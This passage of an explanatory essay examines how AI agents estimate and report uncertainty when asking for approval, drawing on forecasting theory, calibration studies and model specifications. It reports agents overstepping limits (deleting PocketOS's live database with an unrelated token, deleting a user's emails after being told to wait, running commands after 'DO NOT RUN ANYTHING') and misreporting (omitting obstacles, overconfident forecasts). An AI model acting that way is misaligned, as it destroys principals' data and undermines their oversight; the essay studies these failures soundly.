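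Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a manager. Suppose companies mostly move a database when the old server is already failing. Billing systems will then often break around the time of a move, whether or not the move causes the failure, and the true chance of trouble given a move may be 15%. If the chance without a move is also 15%, refusing to move the database doesn't reduce the risk. The manager needs to know how much the action itself changes the risk. Alexander reports no studies of how well AI systems estimate this. The institute plans to test it with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

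Good forecasters can also make the same mistake when the past is a poor guide. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### Talking across a disagreement about Knightian uncertainty

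Two people can look at the same evidence and report very different numbers because they disagree about how much to allow for what their models of the world leave out. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes this in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Some people report what their own model implies, while others first adjust for possible gaps in the model that they can't describe. Ngo calls the adjustment Knightian uncertainty, though much of it would count as ignorance in the narrower sense, because it covers answers nobody has been able to conceive of.

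In Ngo's example, one person says there is a 90% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the other replies that nobody can forecast so precisely. They argue about forecasting, get frustrated and never discuss AI. If the first person had said that they could see very few plausible paths to survival, the second could have asked about those paths, regardless of how likely either of them thought a catastrophe was.

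Ngo recommends making claims about one's model where possible, choosing words that stay true however much the listener allows for the unknown, and saying whether any number given includes such an allowance. An agent following this advice could write, "I found two programs that read from the old server, and both will follow the move. On that basis I'd put the chance of a clash at 2%, without allowing for programs I couldn't see." A manager who distrusts the 2% can still use the information about the two programs.

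It seems that a speaker can do better by naming the circumstances in which the model would fail, much as the Colorado River planners did. This still seems to miss the unknowns outside every category the speaker can name. An agent can name the circumstances it knows about and admit that there may be others.

A manager can respond to unknown dangers without naming them, by moving one customer's records first or keeping the old server running for a week. Ngo is therefore less convincing when he says the allowance often makes little difference to what people should do. He thinks nobody can plan around a possibility they can't conceive of, which may hold in a debate about the distant future.

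Ngo suggests basing the size of the allowance on how long someone has studied the subject and how often their predictions have come true. This is again Knight's idea of judging the estimator, and it requires a record that an agent may not have.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Machine-learning researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two categories, which *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, so no amount of data will let a model predict the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it.

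A common formula separates them by asking several models, or several versions of one model, for a forecast:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + disagreement.

Entropy measures how spread out a forecast is. For a yes-or-no event, it ranges from 0 bits, when the forecaster is certain, to 1 bit, when the forecast is 50%. The first term on the right measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the second measures epistemic uncertainty.

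Savage's two pennies illustrate the formula. If every model treats the penny as fair, each forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and the models agree, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the models treat it as certain to land heads every time and half as certain to land tails, each forecast has an entropy of 0, but the average forecast is still 50%. The whole bit then comes from disagreement, so all the uncertainty is epistemic, and a single toss will resolve it. Someone who reports only "50%" leaves out this split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which the formula recovers.

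This distinction is close to the one between risk and Knightian uncertainty, but it depends on whether more evidence would help, while Knight's depends on whether the evidence supports a probability. For example, an agent may not know whether the new server has enough disk space or whether customers will like a redesign. Both uncertainties are epistemic, but one command will settle the first, and perhaps nobody can settle the second beforehand.

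Neither category covers an outcome missing from the list. The agent first gave the database move a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of a failed copy, a forecast with an entropy of 0.47 bits. After discovering the billing clash, it gave the three outcomes probabilities of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2, and the entropy rose to 1.10 bits. By this measure, the agent was more than twice as uncertain once it understood the situation better, so a manager who saw only the entropy would have trusted it more before the discovery.

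Fauriat (2026) points out in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that what an analysis leaves out "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all". One of Fauriat's examples is the financial models used before 2008, which never produced a scenario in which mortgages failed across the whole country at once. He proposes a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether an analysis uses the right variables and categories.

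Fauriat argues that no formal method can treat ignorance from inside the analysis, and recommends practices such as imagining beforehand that a project has failed and asking why, or having an opponent review it. That is slightly too pessimistic, because the Good-Turing method can estimate the chance of a new type of incident. But the estimate depends on how someone chooses to define the types, so the problem Fauriat describes recurs in that choice.

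Language models have one advantage over a program with a fixed list of outcomes, because they can write down any outcome that people have words for. If an agent drafts its list of dangers ten times, comparing the drafts will reveal the billing clash even if it appears in only one. But if the clash appears in none of them, the drafts will agree, and the agent will seem to know the dangers even though it has missed one.

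### Why the split suits agents badly

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fails for agents that talk to users, partly because researchers don't agree on what the terms mean. Savage's trick penny, for example, lands either always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is the greatest possible if measured by disagreement between models, but almost none if measured by the number of models still in the running, because only two are left. A third definition depends on how much similar data the model has seen, so it gives no answer until someone describes the data.

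Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, they rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A system that reports both estimates may therefore give little more information than one that reports either alone.

Their more important objection is that an agent can ask questions. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country. If a user asks for the date and the agent has to answer at once, no amount of training will remove that uncertainty, so it looks aleatoric, but if the agent can ask "In which country?", the uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. Whether it can be reduced depends on when the agent decides to stop asking.

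The doubt about the billing clash is also reducible only if the agent has time to investigate, for example if it may spend a day on a rehearsal rather than having to finish the move tonight. The agent would tell the manager more by saying what would reduce the doubt, how long that would take and how much it would expect to learn than by calling the doubt "epistemic". Kirchhof and colleagues similarly want an agent to report which possibilities compete, why it can't decide between them and what would help. They accept that a number is better when the report goes to another program, such as one that blocks any action whose chance of harm exceeds a set limit.

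Ambiguous instructions are also harder for models to detect than one might expect. A common method has a model write several clarified versions of a question, answer each, and treat differences between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show that this method can fail in two ways. A model with little relevant knowledge may give the same guess for every version, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two versions that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

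Comparing the clarified versions directly, without using the answers, raised the average detection score on three sets of questions from 60.85 to 63.34, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It also took far less computing. But 63 is still a poor score, so an agent told to "delete the old volume" can't yet be relied on to notice that two volumes fit the description.

### Whether models know when they are wrong

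A model's confidence ratings can separate its right answers from its wrong ones well and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. These ratings separate the two perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% literally would expect nearly all of the wrong answers to be right.

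The study tested the first ability in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". After each answer they rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Models that are better at a task also detect their own mistakes more easily, so the study compared each model's ratings with those an ideal observer of the same skill would give. A ratio of 1 between the two would mean the model had used all the information available to it. Every ratio fell between 0.5 and 1, and the best model varied by task.

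So the ratings are informative, but less than they could be, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about performance on another. The models also responded sensibly to stakes, giving an answer less readily when the prompt warned that it was risky. This is useful when an agent acts alone, but an agent that adjusts its forecasts in the same way before asking for approval is being cautious on the principal's behalf without telling them.

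Admitting ignorance of a fact is a separate skill, and leading models differ widely in it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates how often a model guessed, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it didn't get right. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

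These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that fails to answer 30% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of those gives a wrong answer about 18% of the time. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero and be useless. Still, the large gap between 59% and 4% suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains and configures its model. An agent that guesses where the backups are is worse for its principal than one that admits it doesn't know, because the admission gives the principal a reason to look for them.

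### Predicting success at agent tasks

An agent has to predict much more than whether it will answer a question correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

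Barkan and colleagues also offered models jobs in which failure was costly. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted jobs they should have refused. Only some models became less overconfident after seeing their earlier failures. These results are a reason to show an agent's record to both the agent and its principal.

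In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Jean Kaddour and colleagues asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after the work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Forecasts made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agents had more information by then, but the difference was not always significant. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates. Newer models may well do better, but a manager would be unwise to rely on an agent's 90% forecast without knowing how often that agent has succeeded when it predicted 90%.

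Failing at a task is also different from causing harm. An agent can move a database exactly as instructed and count the move as a success, even though it broke the billing system.

### Questions without a settled answer

More thinking usually helps with arithmetic. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tested whether it also helps with questions that involve Knightian uncertainty, including forecasts of events that won't recur, invented situations, moral dilemmas and contests against unpredictable opponents. Seven models answered 45 questions, including comparison questions with definite answers, at five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited.

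Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the Knightian questions by about 17 percentage points (plausible range 8 to 25), with no such loss on the comparison questions. The effect was clear in the capable mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two most advanced systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Bogdan's explanation is that each further consideration adds more noise than information when a reasoner can't tell which ones are reliable.

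Accuracy is an awkward measure here because someone has to decide what counts as a good reply to a dilemma such as how to allocate a single ventilator between two patients, one of Bogdan's examples. The effect was also weaker in the most advanced systems, so it is risky to extend the result to the models of late 2026. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that an agent will resolve a doubt simply by thinking longer.

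None of these tests requires a model to sort the possible consequences of an action into those with a sound probability, those without one, and those it may have missed. In a direct test, an agent would write such a list before acting in a copy of a real system. Evaluators would then check which of the actual effects it had listed and how accurate its probabilities were. Until agents pass a test like this, a principal should treat "I have considered all the risks" as a claim that the agent looked for risks, not as evidence that it found them all.

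### A cautious number for the chance of harm

An agent that can't be sure which account of the world is right could report the highest probability of harm that any reasonable account implies. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues worked out a version of this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They wanted a number that a separate program could compute before each action, so that the program could block the action if the number was too high.

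Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about the billing system, and has weighted them by how well they fit the evidence so far.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance that the move causes a clash |
|---|---|---|
| The billing system doesn't use the old server | 85% | 1% |
| It finds the server by name | 12% | 4% |
| It finds the server at a fixed address | 3% | 95% |

The weighted average is about 4%, which is below the manager's break-even probability of 10% and favours the move. The cautious method discards hypotheses whose weight is below a cut-off, say 1%, and takes the highest chance of harm among the rest:

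chance of harm under the true hypothesis ≤ highest chance of harm under any hypothesis still in the set.

The bound here is 95%, so a program that blocked anything above 10% would stop the move. If the agent then reads the billing system's settings and rules out a fixed address, the bound drops to 4% and the move can go ahead, so the agent has a reason to check those settings.

The bound holds whenever the true hypothesis is still in the set, and there is a limit on the chance that it drops out. If the agent updates its weights correctly, the chance that the true hypothesis ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting weight is at most δ. A true hypothesis that starts at 20% therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 1%, which is a twentieth of 20%. (Bengio and colleagues prove more refined versions, including one for independent data in which the bound eventually always holds.)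 No more than five hypotheses can start at 20%, so an agent with a longer list needs a lower cut-off to keep the same guarantee. A lower cut-off retains more far-fetched hypotheses, which usually raises the bound.

The bound is related to the maxmin model and is already cautious, so a cautious manager who sees only "95%" would apply caution twice. The agent should also report the average and say which hypothesis produced the bound.

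The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list from the start. A missing hypothesis has a starting weight of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The weight instead moves towards whichever listed hypothesis best fits the evidence, and the bound can settle at a low figure that looks well supported. Suppose that, before the deletion at PocketOS, an agent had listed several hypotheses about what was on the storage volume, all assuming that the backups were somewhere else. Each would have made a permanent loss very unlikely, so the bound would have been low too.

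Adding a hypothesis called "something else" doesn't fix this, because the agent must then supply a chance of harm under that hypothesis. If it enters 100%, the bound is 100% for every action while "something else" stays above the cut-off, so the program blocks everything. If it enters a lower figure, the bound is no more reliable than that guess.

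## AI agents that ask for approval, 2025 to 2026

Commercial agents usually ask for approval because the action is of a listed type, such as running a command, or because the model determines that it should check. This is simpler than estimating the chance of harm and interrupting people only when it exceeds a set threshold. What the principal learns about the consequences depends on which part of the system wrote the request.

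### Where a request can come from

The model itself can decide to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires agents to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. A user can set the scope through a product option, such as letting a coding assistant apply its changes automatically, or agree on it with the agent at the start of a task.

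In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel's location, a budget of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. The user can correct any of these. But the list doesn't include whether the bookings are refundable, which a user would most want to know if the meetings might move.

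The harness, the program that runs the model's commands, can also stop an action. It receives the exact command but no information about what the model was unsure of. The user normally answers the harness's approval prompts, though in Claude Code an automated check now handles most of them. Some products restrict the agent for a whole phase of work. Cursor markets a Plan Mode that is supposed to limit its agent to reading files until the user approves a plan. But Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed the failure to a critical bug.

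Finally, the service that receives the command can request confirmation, and it may have the best information. The hosting company Railway, for example, knew where its customers' backups were, yet its interface deleted a storage volume on a single command without confirmation. Crane wants such services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message.

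### What OpenAI asks its models to disclose

The section "Control and communicate side effects" in the 2025 Model Spec lists spending money, sending emails, deleting files and widening access to data among its examples of side effects. In a sample exchange, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant clearly discloses a known side effect by warning that both "could be hard to undo if I make a mistake". It offers to show the user the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

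The section is less clear about uncertain effects. If the agent doesn't know how the user would weigh side effects against cost, speed and quality, it should ask where practical. If it still doesn't know, it should make reasonable assumptions "while ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios". This resembles the Colorado River water planners' search for a robust action. However, the rule covers how the agent should choose, not what it should report, and it deals with doubt about what the user wants more than doubt about what will happen.

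OpenAI also wants models to minimise "bad surprises", which it defines as unexpected, lasting harms that the user might not have meant to allow. The rule covers dangers that are obvious to the agent but unknown to the user. It also covers dangers that neither has thought of, since backups, rehearsals and reversible steps limit damage that nobody foresaw. But the section does not require an agent to tell the user that its list of side effects may be incomplete.

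OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is to help models exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar in practice, but notes that the section on side effects has moved from "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to "user" level. He regrets the change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

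It may matter more when someone other than the user gives the instructions. Under the 2025 definitions, developers can also override user-level rules, and Mowshowitz describes the hierarchy as fundamentally unchanged. A company that builds an agent on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to omit warnings about side effects, and the company's customers might never see that instruction. OpenAI's separate honesty rules would still apply, but omitting a warning isn't lying. A user who knowingly waives the warnings is in a better position, much like a principal who tells a human agent to leave out the details.

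Models must still treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This part of the old section stays at root level.

The new version also gives more guidance on assumptions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should state its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. In the example, an agent that pays invoices automatically stops to ask when a supplier's bank details have changed. The agent may have no idea how likely fraud is, but it can still say what has changed. A model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.

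Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes minimising harm as including accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of an action, and honesty as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The word "foreseeable" sets the same limit as the European Union's AI Act. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", meaning those that the user has missed and the model has seen. The new rules therefore cover known side effects and, in more general terms, uncertain ones. For harms that nobody has foreseen, they rely on precautions and have no equivalent of the American rule that volunteers in a medical experiment may need to hear about "currently unforeseeable" risks.

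*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook. The 2025 version contained the same admission.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models, relies more on judgement than on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer relevant information, which covers known side effects, and to be calibrated about its confidence, which covers uncertain ones. Anthropic also writes that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. The closest it comes to addressing unforeseen effects is to list Claude's limited access to information among the reasons for caution when the stakes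 are high. That amounts to awareness of unawareness, but Anthropic only asks Claude to be careful and lets it decide whether to tell the user why.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, requires a model to put human control ahead of finishing its task, and to fail the task if the alternative is to work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The requirement would protect a principal against some unforeseen harms even if the agent disclosed nothing, because an agent that stops at an obstacle can't cause harm by working around it. The agent would still need to tell the principal what the obstacle was.

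### What the PocketOS agent had not checked

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 shows how much an action can depend on unstated premises. According to Crane, the agent deleted the storage volume with an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete live data.

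| What the deletion depended on | What was true | What would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test environment would lose data | The volume held the live database | Checking whether the environments shared the volume |
| The agent could properly use the token | PocketOS had created it for managing domains | Asking Crane |
| A recent backup would survive | The backups were on the same volume | Reading Railway's documentation |
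| Crane would want this fix | He had not asked for any deletion | Asking Crane |

The agent told Crane nothing before the deletion. Afterwards it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" (staging is the test environment) and hadn't checked whether the volume was shared. Even setting that explanation aside, the agent had either not looked or not asked on each of the four points, and calling this Knightian uncertainty or ignorance would be misleading.

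It was harder to predict whether the data would be lost permanently. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The company recovered it two days after the deletion, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). If Railway didn't know, an agent could hardly have given a probability of recovery beforehand. It could have reported the Knightian uncertainty by saying that permanent loss was possible and that nobody had established how likely it was.

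If the agent had asked, "May I delete the staging volume to fix a credential error?", Crane might well have said yes, since losing test data is rarely serious. The request would have been sincere but would have described the volume incorrectly. If the agent had instead written, "I am assuming that only the test environment uses this volume, and I haven't checked," Crane would have had a reason to say no, or at least to have the agent check first.

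### An instruction that disappeared

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). The agent began deleting emails without waiting for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

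The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost her instruction when it condensed all that mail to fit the model's working memory. The test inbox was therefore a reference class that, like Knight's soldiers in the Philippines, differed in the one respect that mattered, which here was size.

The agent knew what deleting an email does, but it either lacked the rule that it needed permission or ignored it. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had violated it. Her question had just reminded it of the rule, so this reply doesn't show whether it had the rule when it acted. If it had lost the rule, it could have reread her original message, though it had no obvious reason to. Rules about honest approval requests don't help with this failure, because an agent that has forgotten it must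 ask won't write a request. The harness could have held every deletion until Yue approved it, regardless of what the model remembered.

### Agents that act on assumptions

OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested what agents do when the missing details matter. They gave nine models 90 tasks, in three groups of 30, on a simulated desktop computer. An AI judge recorded whether each agent showed an unwanted intention and whether the agent carried it out.

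| Type of task | Example | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context makes a harmless instruction harmful | Post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| The instruction is ambiguous or incomplete | Run "a script" that tidies a folder containing two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| The goal is contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by giving everyone access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

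In the folder example, agents often chose a script by its name and ran it without reading it, deleting every file. Opening both scripts would have taken seconds. Other agents made up email addresses or the amount of a money transfer. In an approval request, an invented amount would look exactly like one the user had supplied.

These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Weak models appeared safer than strong ones only because they often failed to finish what they had started. Reminding agents to consider the context, or to reflect before acting, reduced the problem, but much of it remained. The judge agreed with people on 93.75% of its verdicts in a sample of 48 runs, so it was probably not the main source of error.

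An agent in that test could act, declare the task finished or declare that it had failed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models and let agents consult a simulated principal as well. Its 286 tasks were built from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and look at a forum for help. Some agents find the fix but also post the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

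Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The overall rate, too, is likely to be higher than in ordinary work, because the tasks came from situations where agents had already gone wrong.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high). It seemed to help OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and hurt Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically reliable, according to SmarterArticles. Agents that finished more tasks were no better at staying within their authority. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers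 have trained models to resist attacks but not to recognize that a request to fix one thing doesn't authorize them to fix everything near it.

Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. If these two groups cover all the runs, the figures imply that agents consulted in only about a third of them. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see. But it probably had some effect, since the simulated principal refused any forbidden action an agent proposed.

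The remaining 14.0% may be partly due to how that principal behaved. It answered questions but never volunteered where the limits were, so an agent could ask about one thing, get a helpful answer and then overstep somewhere else. Similarly, a manager who answers only the question asked can approve a database move without hearing about the billing system.

The newest models also leave out information they have. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as the older model on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but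 don't always do so unprompted. Such omissions are particularly unhelpful to a principal. If an agent doesn't mention that it couldn't open the log of past moves, the manager will assume that the agent's forecast takes the log into account.

### How doubt disappears between components

An agent can also give a false impression when every part of it reports honestly. Many agents have separate components for planning, searching, running commands and writing to the user. Each passes on its result, usually without the uncertainty behind it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this confidence laundering, because a shaky decision ends up looking sound.

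In their example, a component has to choose one of three search queries. It may be confident, giving them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Or it may be nearly indifferent, with probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Either way it sends the first query, and the search tool receives exactly the same text. In symbols, let π be the probabilities over the options and Φ the step that selects one of them. Then

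Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), although π₁ ≠ π₂.

Nobody can recover the probabilities from the selected query alone. The two cases have entropies of about 0.33 and 1.58 bits, the second almost the maximum for three options, but this difference is lost in the handoff.

Suppose one component of the manager's agent searches old documents to find out which server the billing system uses. It estimates a 55% chance that billing uses another server and a 45% chance that it uses the old one. The form it fills in has room for only one answer, so it enters "another server". A planning component uses this answer to infer that the move won't affect billing. The component that writes the approval request then tells the manager, "No effect on billing expected." That message accurately reports what the last component received, but it omits the 45% chance that billing uses the old server.

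The problem grows with the number of handoffs. If a plan depends on four results, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each component treats its input as certain, the approval request may show only the last step's 80%, or no percentage at all.

A later component can look for signs of trouble, such as a source that contradicts the result, but it then has to estimate the doubt again from the outside. The earlier component could instead send a confidence score with each result. Shi and colleagues found that adding an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested, but they object that one number doesn't show why a result is doubtful or what to do about it. For example, an agent has reason to ask the user when an instruction is unclear, and to search again when its search finds too little.

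One proposal is to pass on part of the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it computes before it answers. In a test of this idea, a small model, Qwen-1.5B, used web searches to answer each question 20 times, and it was counted as uncertain if its answers varied a lot in meaning. The answer with the internal state was better for detecting this uncertainty than the answer alone, with a score, or with a description in words.

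The test somewhat favours the internal state, because the task was to predict how much that same model's answers varied. It also measures consistency, not truth, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. A manager can't read a list of internal numbers, and Shi and colleagues accept that people would also need a readable summary. In an approval request, one sentence explaining that two documents disagreed about the server would give the manager most of the missing information.

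The same thing can happen to instructions and permissions. The agent probably lost Yue's rule when one of its stages condensed the mail for the next. The token at PocketOS carried no record of its purpose, so the agent could learn only that it worked when it tried it.

### What reviewers miss

A good request is of little use if the person approves it without checking it. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of the testers missed a clearly dangerous command. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half the requests were bad, people who saw the short description approved 55.0% of the bad ones. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but it seems likely that people miss more when danger is rare, and in real use it is much rarer than one request in two.

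None of these figures measures whether people read the requests. Someone who approves 97% of prompts may be reading each one and finding nothing wrong. Even careful readers may not understand what a command does. People who don't read the requests need to be interrupted less often, and those who read without understanding need better descriptions of what they are approving.

Adding human review to an automated check may also protect less than it seems to. Anthropic's check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If people then approved 86.4% of those, about 9.5% would get past both, so human review would stop only 1.5 of every 100 dangerous commands. This assumes that the check and the people miss commands independently. The benefit would be smaller if the commands the check misses are also harder for people to catch, and larger if catching them depends on something only the user knows.

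More informative approval requests take longer to review. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, someone who handles 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on the most informative version, compared with 27 for the short one. Few people would keep that up for long, and OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

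This makes it hard to act on the finding that agents overstep less when they consult. Each extra question may prevent a mistake, but it also uses up some of the attention the principal will need for the next one. Agreeing on a scope at the start avoids many of these questions, and works well for matters both sides can list in advance, such as a budget or a set of folders. It works less well for effects that the agent discovers only partway through the job, when it has to decide whether they are worth an interruption.

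## What an approval request should say about each kind of unknown

The agent can now write a full approval request for the manager's database move. In this invented example, moving to a new server gains $20,000 if it succeeds and loses $180,000 if it fails. The agent has a good record of how often copying goes wrong and a rough idea of whether the billing system will keep working, but it can't be sure it has found every program that reads the old database.

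### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that the move fails. On average, approving it brings in

(1 − p) × $20,000 − p × $180,000 = $20,000 − p × $200,000.

Refusing brings in nothing, so approving is better on average whenever p is below

$20,000 / ($20,000 + $180,000) = 10%.

The break-even probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The agent can calculate it without knowing how likely failure is, but the result depends on dollar amounts that the manager may know better, so the agent should state the amounts it used. If a failure would also lose the company its largest customer, bringing the loss to $380,000, the break-even probability falls to 5%. If instead the old server is so unreliable that leaving the database there loses $10,000 on average, approving is the better choice up to a 15% probability of failure.

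American regulators use the same test when they can't measure what a rule will achieve. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, asks how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be to justify the cost. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, at a likely cost of $546 million to $620 million, but it could price only $265 million to $396 million of the benefits. The rule made sense only if the other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child, were worth roughly $200 million or more. People can debate that threshold more easily than a bare statement that the benefits are important.

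Farber's *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, warns that the test can make a hard decision look easy. Some losses are hard to price. If a failed move could expose customers' medical records, the people in charge may never agree on a dollar figure, and the agent would do better to describe the harm than to invent a threshold. The test also assumes that the manager cares only about the average result. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $180,000 should insist on a chance of failure well below 10%.

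### A failure rate with a record behind it

The hosting company has logged 240 similar moves, and copying failed in 6 of them, or 2.5%. At that rate, the move gains $15,000 on average. This is risk, so the agent should give the failure rate. It should also give the reference class, the sample size and any way this case differs, because any of these could reverse the decision.

Sample size matters because a short record can show the same failure rate as a long one. If 6 of 240 moves failed, the observed rate is 2.5% and the true rate is probably between 1% and 5%, a range entirely below the break-even probability. If 1 of 40 had failed, the observed rate would still be 2.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 13%.

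The reference class can mislead even when the record is long. Suppose that 200 of the moves involved newer databases, of which 2 failed, and 40 involved older ones, of which 4 failed. The overall failure rate is 2.5%, but for older databases it is 10%, exactly the rate at which approving stops being worthwhile. If the agent can split the log by age, it should report the rate for databases like this one. If the log doesn't give ages, the agent can still tell the manager that this database is 12 years old. The manager may then decide that 2.5% is too optimistic, without the agent having to make up a correction.

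### A billing clash somewhere between 3% and 25%

The move might also break the billing system. The maker of the billing software reports trouble in 3% of moves where the software looks up the server by name, as the manual recommends. But two of the company's eight other old systems used a fixed address and broke when their servers moved. Neither group is a good reference class for this billing system, so the agent can support only a range, from 3% to 25%. Considered alone, this range puts the expected result anywhere from a gain of $14,000 to a loss of $30,000.

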